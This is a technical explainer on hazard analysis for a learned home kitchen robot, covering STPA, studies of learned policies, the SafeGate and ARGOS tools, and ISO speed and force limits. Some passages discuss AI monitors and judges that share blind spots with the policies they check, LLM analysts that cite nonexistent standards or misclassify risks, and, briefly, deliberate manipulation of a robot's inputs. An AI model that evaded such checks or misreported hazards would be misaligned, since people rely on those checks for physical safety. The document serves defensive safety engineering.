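These scenarios lead to more detailed constraints:

- Where someone could step into its path, the base must move slowly enough to stop before reaching them, even on a wet floor.
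- The robot must not release a sharp or hot object where the toddler can reach it.
- The gripper must hold its load if it loses power, and an adult must be able to open it by hand.
- After a stop, the robot must discard the interrupted movement and plan again from new images.
- An adult must be able to push the stopped robot out of a doorway.

An engineer could test each of these. None specifies a technology, because Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing a solution this early can make designers overlook a better one. For instance, the robot might put knives on a high rack or ask an adult to take them.

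### From a forklift death to a kitchen scenario

The "resume" entry in the table comes from the accident at the water-bottling plant, where the driverless forklift restarted and crushed a worker. To apply that record to another machine, an analyst keeps only the conditions that don't depend on forklifts. Those conditions are that an obstruction stopped the machine, a person reached in from a place the sensors didn't cover, and the machine restarted by itself once the obstruction was gone.

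The kitchen equivalent is the snagged tablecloth. The arm moves as soon as the older adult pulls the cloth free. If they reach under the arm to do this, it blocks the forward camera's view of their hand and can then come down and trap the hand against the table. As with the knife, this can happen even when every component works as designed.

The investigators at the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries had to infer what the victim was doing. This uncertainty matters much less in hazard analysis than it would in court, because a hazard scenario only has to be plausible. The forklift's restart rule would have endangered anyone in that position.

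ISO lists a start command triggered through a sensor as one cause of unexpected start-up. It defines an interlocking guard as one that, when closed, allows the machine to run but does not start it. A guard that also starts the machine is a special type with its own conditions of use. The forklift's sensors worked much like that special type, because clearing the obstacle was enough to start the forklift.

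The scenario adds the constraint that, after an obstruction stops it, the robot must stay still until someone who is clear of it and can see it tells it to continue, so a voice command from the next room should not count. Removing the automatic restart is a design change, and so is making the arm go slack after a snag so that it can't spring forward when the cloth comes free. A sensor under the arm that blocks the restart while a hand is there would be a safeguard. The warning signs and written procedure that the bottling plant already had belong to the last of ISO's three kinds of measure.

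Asking for confirmation has a weakness too. If the robot stops several times a day for no good reason, people will stop looking before they tell it to continue, so reducing false stops is part of the solution.

### What comparisons and robot studies have found

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. But Leveson developed STPA, and some of the evidence they cite comes from workshops devoted to it.

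*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees on safety-critical software. Participants using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21% higher than those using fault trees, but they took an average of 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. STPA might still save money on a real project by finding design errors before they become expensive to fix, but a timed exercise can't show whether it does.

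Most of the evidence on robots comes from case studies. The most detailed covers MammoBot, a two-armed robot that Stefanakos and colleagues are developing to support patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff can't hold the patient because of the radiation. The researchers used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions in the interaction between people and the robot. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts.

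This supports looking beyond component failures, especially for a robot whose user isn't trained. Stefanakos and colleagues note that a patient would encounter MammoBot only once every three years, so a safe design can't depend on the patient's timing. A visitor to a home with the kitchen robot would also have little practice with it. But MammoBot is a prototype with no record of clinical use, so nobody can yet compare the predicted hazards with actual accidents.

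Other studies are narrower. In *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021) analysed a heavy-load arm on a mobile base, but covered only one of the base's controller modes, so hazards that arise when the robot switches modes would need a separate analysis. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) used STPA to examine mistakes a user might make while an assistive robot handed over medicine, a task closer to the work of a home robot.

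Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, also studied an autonomous mobile robot. They produced a list of losses and hazards that other analysts of mobile robots can start from. They found that applying STPA to an existing system differs from applying it to a new one, and that using the right vocabulary matters. Engineers who mean different things by "hazard" will produce lists that are hard to combine.

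The safety consultancy exida reports that STPA on a warehouse vehicle revealed interaction risks that traditional methods did not explicitly address. The analysis also identified less obvious losses, such as workers no longer trusting the vehicle. The firm recommends adding STPA to existing methods, which seems sensible because STPA gives no failure rates. An engineer who wants to know how often the brakes will fail still needs reliability data and probably a fault tree.

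None of these studies measured how many hazards the analysts missed. That would require a complete list of hazards to compare against, and nobody has one for a real robot.

### Who does the analysis, and how long it takes

All four methods depend on human judgement. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) notes that HAZOP and STPA combine diagrams and guide words with human reasoning. The guide word "early" prompts an analyst to think about a gripper opening too soon, but the analyst has to realise that the pot it drops may be full of boiling water. Manjunath and colleagues add that engineers rely heavily on expertise and past cases, but have few real examples to draw on where people and robots work together.

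A team with varied experience will probably think of more hazards. Stefanakos and colleagues worked with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. For the kitchen robot, a parent and a care worker might be as useful as another software engineer. In an example from the University of York, an operator hands a collaborative robot damaged or unsuitable components because of poor training or a misunderstanding. An analyst who pictured only well-trained operators would miss this hazard.

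The work also grows quickly. The control structure above has 12 kinds of command, and checking each one in four ways and in ten situations means answering 480 questions. At five minutes a question, a team of five would spend 40 hours in meetings, or 200 working hours in total, before writing any loss scenarios. Analysts can save time by starting with the worst losses, but they may then miss hazards that look minor at first.

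Software can do some of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* describes using a language model to help complete an analysis and keep track of its parts. Another option is model checking, in which a program checks a formal description of a system against its safety requirements. According to *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, formal methods are not always practical for highly complex systems or those with components nobody can inspect. In both cases, the program works from a description that people have written, so it can't check a room or an object that they left out.

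### No proof that the list is complete

An analyst can show that the team considered every command in the control structure, but not that the control structure includes everything relevant. Gao and colleagues likewise say that STPA cannot guarantee that its model is complete. For example, if the diagram leaves out the toddler's older brother, who also gives the robot instructions, none of the 480 questions will be about him.

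A rough check is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists, using a formula that ecologists apply to animal populations. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{40 \times 35}{28} = 50$$

The teams have found 47 different hazards between them, so by this estimate about three are missing. But the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If there were ten more hazards that neither team could have imagined, the estimate would still be 50. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning when the two lists overlap little, because many hazards are then probably missing. A large overlap doesn't show that the lists are nearly complete, since the teams may just think alike.

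The list can also go out of date. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis done at the design stage loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the design. The kitchen robot's maker would have to review the list after each change to the hardware, the software or the permitted tasks. It should also compare the list with every near miss, because a near miss that matches no scenario on the list shows that the list is incomplete.

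## What changes in hazard analysis when the robot's behaviour is learned?

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) says that machine safety standards usually assume that engineers fully specify the machine's behaviour at the design stage, can list its possible faults, and need to validate it only once. Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, says that none of these assumptions holds for large fleets of robots that use AI. They don't hold for the kitchen robot either, which is also harder to analyse because it takes spoken requests in a family home.

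### No fixed list of functions

An analyst can start with a list of a programmed machine's functions, such as "lift plate" and "lower plate", and ask what could go wrong with each. Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *ARGOS* (2026) that a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, because each new request can create a new function.

The kitchen robot's maker may sell it for clearing tables, but the family will ask it to do other things. Suppose it understands 12 verbs, 40 objects and 20 places. That makes 9,600 one-step instructions, and a team that spent five minutes analysing each would need 800 hours. There would be about 92 million two-step instructions, even before considering who is in the room.

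STPA works better because it starts from the commands inside the system. The kitchen robot has the same 12 kinds of command whatever the family asks for. But the analyst must still work out when a command such as "put the object down" is dangerous, which depends on the object, the surface and who can reach it. For example, "Leave it where I can reach it" is a sensible request when the older adult wants a cup, but not when a four-year-old visitor wants scissors.

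### Drift and updates

A learned policy is most dependable in conditions similar to its training data, but conditions in a home can gradually become less like that data. In December a family may dim the lights and put candles on the table. An older adult may start using a walking frame that the policy has rarely encountered. Nothing in the robot has broken in either case, and probably nobody will tell the maker about the change.

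The maker can also update the robot while the home stays the same. An engineer who edits a programmed arm's routine for pots can show that its routine for plates is unchanged. A learned policy uses the same weights for both tasks, so extra training on pots might change how the robot holds a knife or how close it passes to people.

Part of the hazard analysis still applies after an update to the robot's learned policy. Failing to stop for a toddler is dangerous whichever policy is running, so it stays on the list of unsafe control actions. But the evidence of how often the robot fails to stop applies only to the old version. The maker has to collect it again, even for tasks that the update wasn't supposed to affect. Someone could also cause such failures deliberately by manipulating what the robot senses, hears or learns from.

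### The right movement in the wrong situation

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned policies avoid semantic hazards, such as handing a knife to a toddler. They built pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They then trained four vision-language-action models on only the safe tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks in simulation, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

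The researchers repeated the test on a physical robot arm running π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They used a soft mannequin instead of an infant and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In tasks that involved handing something to the mannequin, the arm succeeded 89% of the time with safe objects and 82% with dangerous ones.

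The arm failed at 60% of the dangerous tasks, but it also failed at 54% of the safe ones, so much of the safety in these results comes from the arm's general inability to complete tasks. A more capable robot with the same training would probably do more harm. This is a problem for the kitchen robot's maker, because any training that helps the robot pass a spoon is likely to help it pass a knife too.

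The researchers also trained the model on examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and then withdraws. On the physical arm, this cut dangerous completions to 0.4% and left safe ones at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that were hard to tell apart, including handing things to a baby. Developers can write such training examples only for dangers they have thought of, so a hazard missed in the analysis can also be missing from the training data.

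### STPA on an AI warehouse robot

At an MIT workshop in March 2026, Negri presented an STPA of a robot that carries goods around a warehouse at up to 2.0 m/s while people work nearby. A neural network combines laser and camera data to detect people and obstacles. The analysis found nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot starts moving again while a person is 0.8 m away, because the network's confidence has recovered. The driverless forklift had a similar flaw.

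Most of the causes in the analysis don't involve a broken part:

- Workers wear yellow vests that don't match the training data.
- The colour of the lighting shifts, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm.
- Fifty robots operate in a system designed for 20, which raises the processing delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, each robot then travels about 0.32 m further before it reacts.

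Negri presents these as scenarios, not as recorded accidents.

The analysis led to eight safety requirements. Their targets are numerical, so engineers can test them, but some are loose. The network must detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which allows up to 1,000 misses. In unfamiliar conditions, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. A robot that started at full speed and braked late could travel nearly 4 m in that time.

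Negri proposes adding a software supervisor that detects drift and slows the robot. In March the supervisor was still in development, and Amazon had not scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a longer trial with 120. The analysis covers a robot with one job in a building with a known layout, so it doesn't show how to handle open-ended requests.

### RL-STPA: disturbing one phase at a time

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An analyst can't open such a policy and find the part that avoids obstacles. The method therefore divides up the task instead of the software:

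1. Define the losses and hazards, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Train the policy on the whole task, then split the task into phases.
3. List the ways in which the policy's actions could be unsafe in each phase.
4. Run each phase repeatedly while perturbing the conditions, for example with sensor noise, a partly blocked view, slow motors or wind.
5. Study the failed runs to find out which conditions led to which unsafe actions.
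6. Limit where the policy may operate, or change its reward and training conditions. After retraining, repeat the analysis from step 2.

The researchers tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They reported results for one phase, flying around an obstacle, with 20 runs in each condition. The drone succeeded in every run without wind, in 95% of runs at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. It succeeded in 90% of runs with no wind and a cluster of three trees instead of one.

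The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the drone's policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. One of the 20 runs at that wind speed failed, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum the researchers had set.

The test showed that performance falls sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so developers know where to test and train next. The researchers added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they did not report whether either helped. They did not fly a physical drone or compare RL-STPA with other hazard analysis methods, and they do not mention any outside safety engineers.

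For the kitchen robot, the phases could be approaching the table, gripping an object, carrying it and putting it down. Developers could add steam, wet tiles and delayed images to each phase. Five such disturbances at five levels each give 3,125 combinations, so 20 runs of each would take 62,500 runs per phase. Only a simulator could do that many, and it might model wet tiles badly. The robot's policy also learns from recordings rather than rewards, so developers would have to correct a weakness with new recordings.

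RL-STPA is a reasonable way to look for drift and to recheck a policy after an update. It is much less useful for open-ended instructions, because it starts from a known task.

### ARGOS: combining physical attributes

ARGOS starts from the instruction itself. It takes a short description of a task and produces hazards and safety requirements in five steps:

1. Software picks out the people, objects and actions in the description.
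2. It looks up their physical attributes in a library written by experts. The entry for a toddler, for example, gives a height of 70 to 95 cm, an unsteady walk and fingers that fit into 5 mm gaps.
3. A language model combines the attributes of up to three of these items and describes how they could lead to harm.
4. The software retrieves relevant parts of safety standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and adds the robot's physical limits.
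5. The model writes a safety requirement that the robot should be able to meet.

In one example, a robot is delivering hot soup when a child runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop and avoids a collision, but the soup spills and scalds the child. An analyst who considered collisions and spills separately could miss this, because preventing the collision causes the spill. The resulting ARGOS requirement is to limit braking when the robot carries something hot.

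That requirement creates a new problem, which the kitchen robot can illustrate. If it brakes at 1.0 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², its stopping distance from full speed doubles from 0.3 m to 0.6 m. To stop within 0.3 m again, including its reaction time of 0.1 s, its speed *v* must satisfy

$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.0} \le 0.3$$

which gives a limit of about 0.68 m/s. The gentler braking is safe only together with a lower speed.

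Chen, Li and colleagues used ARGOS to expand 48 task descriptions into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared it with the same language models given either a plain prompt or instructions to reason step by step about the physics. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. ARGOS averaged 7.26 out of 10 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.43 for the plain prompt and 5.29 for step-by-step reasoning. In one case about delivering hot water, step-by-step reasoning repeated the risk of slipping six times, a kind of output the reviewers called "Correct Nonsense".

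The evidence for the safety requirements is weaker, because only another language model scored them. ARGOS scored 7.97 and the plain prompt 7.38. On hazard scenarios that people also scored, the scoring model's scores were about 1.5 points higher than theirs. The experiment used only text, including a written robot specification, with no simulator or physical robot. The paper doesn't report whether the human reviewers were practising safety engineers or independent of the project.

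ARGOS also depends on what the scene description includes. Its prompt forbids the language model from adding any object or condition that the description doesn't mention or that the task doesn't require. This stops the model from inventing far-fetched accidents, but "clear the table" would produce no hazards involving a toddler unless the description mentioned one.

### SafeGate: checking a command before the robot moves

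*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that moves part of the hazard analysis into the robot's daily operation. SafeGate checks each command before the robot plans how to carry it out. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user and a list of the robot's abilities, then uses a 12-cell matrix to look for hazards. The table gives invented entries for the command "put the knife in the low drawer".

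| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | The blade cuts someone | A moving knife frightens someone | The thin handle slips from the gripper | Someone reaches into the drawer and is cut |
| With the surroundings | The toddler is beside the table | The robot holds the knife in the only doorway | Steam has fogged the cameras | The drawer has no child lock |
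| With the user | The older adult can't step back quickly | The older adult is afraid of the robot | The robot doesn't know who gave the command | The toddler can open the drawer |

The last column is where SafeGate can find semantic hazards, since it covers harm that follows from a task the robot has completed correctly.

SafeGate next matches each hazard to a template, which lists conditions that would prevent it. Fixed rules then decide what happens to the command. SafeGate rejects it if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It refers the command to a person if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise, it authorises the command and draws up a safety contract with three kinds of condition. If the family instead asked the robot to put the knife in the sink, the contract might contain:

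- *Invariant*, which must always hold: the knife stays out of the toddler's reach.
- *Guard*, which must hold before a particular action: the knife is in the sink before the gripper opens.
- *Abort condition*, which stops the robot: the toddler comes within 1 m.

SafeGate checks the robot's plan against these conditions before the robot moves, and monitors the conditions while the robot works. The researchers tested the decision stage on a benchmark of 230 written commands. They compared it with two language models used alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints.

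| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Has no such option |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Has no such option |

SafeGate had the best balance between refusing dangerous commands and allowing useful ones, but it handled ambiguous commands poorly. A request to bring someone "the bottle", for example, is harmless if the bottle holds water but not if it holds bleach. When the right response was to ask a question, SafeGate did so less than a third of the time, far less often than either language model working alone.

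In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28. But a system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30. Obi and colleagues also used a physical robot, but reported only qualitative results for it. They wrote the first template library themselves, and they say experts annotated the benchmark but don't identify them.

SafeGate would be awkward to use in a home. When no template fits a hazard, it asks the user to create one, which a parent holding a toddler is unlikely to do well. The monitor also checks its conditions before and after each action. If carrying a pot across the kitchen counts as one action, a child could walk into the robot's path between checks. A policy like π0.5 outputs each subtask as text before the robot moves, so a gate could check that text, but the movement may not match it.

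### Language models as hazard analysts

ARGOS and SafeGate both use a language model to identify hazards, and engineers have also tried such models for ordinary hazard analysis at the design stage. Their clearest advantage is thoroughness. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working systematically through the STPA checklist, with practitioners reviewing the results. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a model that linked hazards to losses proposed many false links but also found valid ones that the experts behind the STPA Handbook had missed.

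A model can still skip items on a long list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that prevents this by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. For the kitchen robot's 12 commands and four types of unsafe action, the program would create 48 slots.

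The number of unsafe control actions identified still varied widely between models. When five models analysed the same three systems, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 per system. The longer lists aren't necessarily better, because the researchers measured coverage by keyword search and did not compare the results with a human expert's analysis.

Tetteh and colleagues warn that models may also cite safety standards that don't exist, or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Adding 21 specific rules to the prompt raised the average score on 20 trick requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

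Judging the size of a risk seems harder for models than naming it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of nine recent models with hazard analyses by certified car safety engineers. Most scores for identifying the people at risk were above 0.9 out of 1, but scores for explaining how the fault would lead to harm in the particular situation were only about 0.2. The models also often chose the wrong risk class, and put 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the class that needs none. That error rate rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning.

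The study covered only one type of fault, unintended drive force in a car, so the percentages may not apply to robots. They are still a good reason not to let a model rule out hazards. The team can reject a false hazard in a few minutes, but may never see a real one that the model wrongly ruled out.

People who review a model's list may also stop looking for hazards that aren't on it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that cares for older people at home. A model's list might mainly cover collisions and mechanical faults and omit how someone with dementia would react to the robot. Reviewers who start from that list may then spend most of their time checking its entries. Siddique estimates the share at 60 to 70%, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

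Siddique recommends that people and the model work separately and then combine their results, or that people write their own list first and then ask the model what they missed. Both precautions take little effort. The parent, the care worker and the engineers analysing the kitchen robot could write down the hazards they see before anyone opens the model's list.

### Shared blind spots

A language model that checks a robot may have the same gaps as the policy that controls it. Vision-language-action models are built on vision-language models, which are trained on much the same kinds of text and images as the models engineers would use for hazard analysis. If a danger rarely appears in that data, both may miss it.

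Chen, Gao and colleagues tested a vision-language model as a judge that could stop a policy before it did something dangerous. The judge detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. Its average detection rate across seven categories was 77%.

That average can be misleading. The physical arm completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the judge missed 23% of hazards on average. Multiplying the two suggests that about 9% of dangerous tasks would get past both. For throwing away valuables, however, the arm succeeded 41% of the time and the judge caught nothing, so the combined figure is

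$$0.41 \times 1.00 = 0.41$$

or more than four times as high. This is only an illustration, because the judge's results come from a different set of tests from the arm's, but it shows how much protection can disappear when the two fail on the same kind of task.

The judge's success with fire and electrical hazards is more encouraging. The policies carried out dangerous tasks of these kinds, even though the judge, a similar kind of model, could recognise the danger. The researchers suggest that training a model to produce movements may suppress its knowledge of danger or stop that knowledge from affecting its actions. If so, a language model can be a useful check on a policy even when the two have similar origins.

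None of these studies directly measured how often an analyst and a controller miss the same hazards. The kitchen robot's maker could test this by giving both the same dangerous tasks, written by people who had used neither model, and counting how often the controller went ahead with a task that the analyst had classed as safe. Using a second language model from another company might reduce the overlap, but that model may have been trained on many of the same web pages. A care worker who has watched a toddler open a drawer has learned about the danger from experience.

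## Which protections work even if the learned controller is wrong?

An independent protection is a safeguard that does not rely on the learned policy. To judge one, an engineer can assume that the policy sends the worst command the motors could carry out, such as driving the base at full speed towards a toddler, and check whether the safeguard would still stop the robot or limit the harm. A language model that reviews the policy's plans is a doubtful safeguard, because it may share the policy's cameras and much of its training data.

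### Fences, interlocks and stops

A fence protects people whatever the robot behind it does. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* explains that ISO 13857 sets the size and position of fences so that nobody can reach over or around them, while ISO 13855 covers light curtains and laser scanners, which detect a person without a physical barrier. An interlock connects the gate to the stop circuit. It is independent of the learned controller only if it acts directly on the motors, rather than sending the controller a stop request.

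IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control with the power left on. If the kitchen robot is holding a hot pot, cutting the power at once may let the arms sag. Leaving the power on keeps the pot level, but somebody then has to make sure the policy can't move the robot again.

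Monitored standstill works even if the learned controller is wrong, because a separate circuit checks that the robot is still and cuts the power if it moves. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, with the 2025 edition, which includes monitored standstill. Other functions in the 2025 edition limit the robot's stopping time and distance, or block a restart until somebody resets it. Such a restart interlock would have kept the driverless forklift in Washington State from moving when the plastic came free.

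A monitored speed limit works similarly. The circuit reads the speed of the wheels or joints and stops the robot if it goes over the limit, whatever speed the policy asked for. The maker also has to protect the limit setting. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition covers checksums for safety settings, which are short codes that reveal whether a setting has changed. Without one, a faulty update could raise the base's limit from 0.3 to 1.0 m/s without anyone noticing.

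### How often a safety function may fail

Safety circuits can also fail, so engineers grade them by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that the protection would not work when needed. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | None |
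| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b | 1 |
| 1 in a million to 3 in a million | c | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | 3 |

A circuit's safety level depends on more than its failure rate. The designer also has to consider how the circuit detects its own faults, whether one fault can disable both halves of a duplicated circuit, and how to avoid design errors.

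According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218 now requires PL b or SIL 1 for small, slow robots (Class I) and PL d and SIL 2 for the rest (Class II). A Class I robot has an arm of no more than 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. The standard excludes consumer products for the home but is still a useful benchmark. The kitchen robot would be in Class II at 1.0 m/s.

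If 10,000 kitchen robots each ran 300 hours a year, they would run 3 million hours in total. Across that fleet, a safety function at PL b would fail dangerously 9 to 30 times a year, and one at PL d at most three times. None of these failures hurts anyone by itself, but each leaves a household without that protection until the fault is detected.

These levels don't measure how well a working sensor detects people. The sensor in the earlier fault tree missed the toddler once in 1,000 times because steam had fogged the lens. If 10,000 robots with such sensors each needed a protective stop once a day, the sensors would miss ten times a day in total, even with no broken parts. The problem grows when the detector is a learned model. For example, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people and sets the robot's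 speed accordingly. A PL d rating for the computer that runs such a detector wouldn't show how often the detector overlooks a child under a table.

### How far away the robot must start to stop

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before it can touch anyone. The shortest distance that allows this is the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that ISO 10218 has since absorbed:

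$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

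The usual value for the person's speed is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) attributes this value to ISO 13855, and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that it applies when the person's actual speed is not measured.

The kitchen robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop. If it brakes evenly from 1.0 m/s, the distance before the allowances is

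$$1.6 \times 0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 \text{ m}$$

The person's walking accounts for 0.8 m of this. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both the person and the robot are moving during that time. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time needed to collect and process sensor data as part of the reaction time. If the kitchen robot sent its images to a remote server and waited 0.2 s for an answer, it would need 1.62 m.

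Faster sensors shorten the separation distance, though published examples need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* describes an arm with a top speed of 5 m/s and its own proximity sensors, which reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. The paper gives a separation distance of only 0.236 m, before the allowances for reach and the person's position. That figure assumes the arm travels 5 cm while stopping. If the arm braked evenly from 5 m/s in that time, it would travel 25 cm, and the separation distance would be about 0.44 m.

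### The same distance in a small kitchen

If reach and sensor error add 0.3 m, the kitchen robot needs 1.4 m of clear space on every side at full speed. With a base 0.5 m wide, the clear zone is 3.3 m across, wider than many kitchens. The distance also applies to every moving part that could hurt someone, so an outstretched arm makes the zone larger.

The robot can move closer to people if it slows down. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, published in 2022, rearranges the formula to give the highest permitted speed at each distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) assumes constant braking, as the calculation above does. For the kitchen robot, the results are:

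| Distance to the nearest person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |

The robot could therefore work slowly on one side of the room while someone cooks on the other. It could not hand anyone a plate, because it would have to stop before the person could take it.

Better tracking would let the robot come somewhat closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere a person and the robot could be in the next moments, and let the robot continue as long as those regions don't overlap. The robot can then keep moving while about 0.2 m from someone, if sensors measure the person's position continuously. In a kitchen, a table or an open cupboard door can interrupt those measurements.

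The formula also assumes that the sensor detects the person in time. If a toddler comes round a door 0.7 m from the robot, the sensor cannot detect the child at the required 1.4 m. Near a doorway, the robot should therefore move as if someone were standing behind the door, which here means no faster than 0.30 m/s. An older child running at 3 m/s increases the required distance from 1.4 m to 2.1 m. The formula does not prevent a person from walking into a stopped robot.

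### How fast an arm may touch a face

A robot that hands things to people has to come within touching distance, so its designers must limit how hard it can hit them. ISO/TS 15066 calls this power and force limiting. It sets a maximum force for each part of the human body and uses a simple collision model to convert that force into a maximum speed for the robot.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed step by step. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent soft tissue. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed energy equal to

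$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

A spring pressed with force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal and using the highest permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the face, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a maximum force of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kg. Zanella and colleagues estimate the effective mass of a Franka Panda, a research arm, at 5.545 kg without a gripper or load. If the kitchen robot's arms were similar, µ would be 2.45 kg and

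$$v_{\max} = \frac{65}{\sqrt{2.45 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 0.15 \text{ m/s}$$

If the head is against a wall and can't move back, µ rises to the full 5.545 kg and the limit falls to 0.10 m/s. At that speed, the arm takes five seconds to reach half a metre across the table.

Other parts of the body tolerate faster contact. With a more exact estimate of the arm's mass, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of about 2.2 m/s for a hand that is free to move and 0.22 m/s for a face. A maker who wants the higher speed needs a sensor that can distinguish a hand from a face before contact. Without one, the robot has to assume that any contact will be with a face, which is sensible in the kitchen anyway because the toddler's face is at table height.

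The base needs its own limit because it is much heavier. For an adult's lower leg, ISO/TS 15066 lists a maximum force of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 75 kg. It lets designers at least double the force for contact shorter than half a second, except on the head. With the whole 60 kg robot behind it, a hard-edged base could then hit the leg at up to about 0.18 m/s, so a base that drives at 0.3 m/s near people is too fast. A soft bumper that compresses about 7 mm under the maximum force would keep the impact within the limit, but the base would roll another 5 cm before stopping. If the person is against a cabinet, the base needs a thicker bumper or a lower speed.

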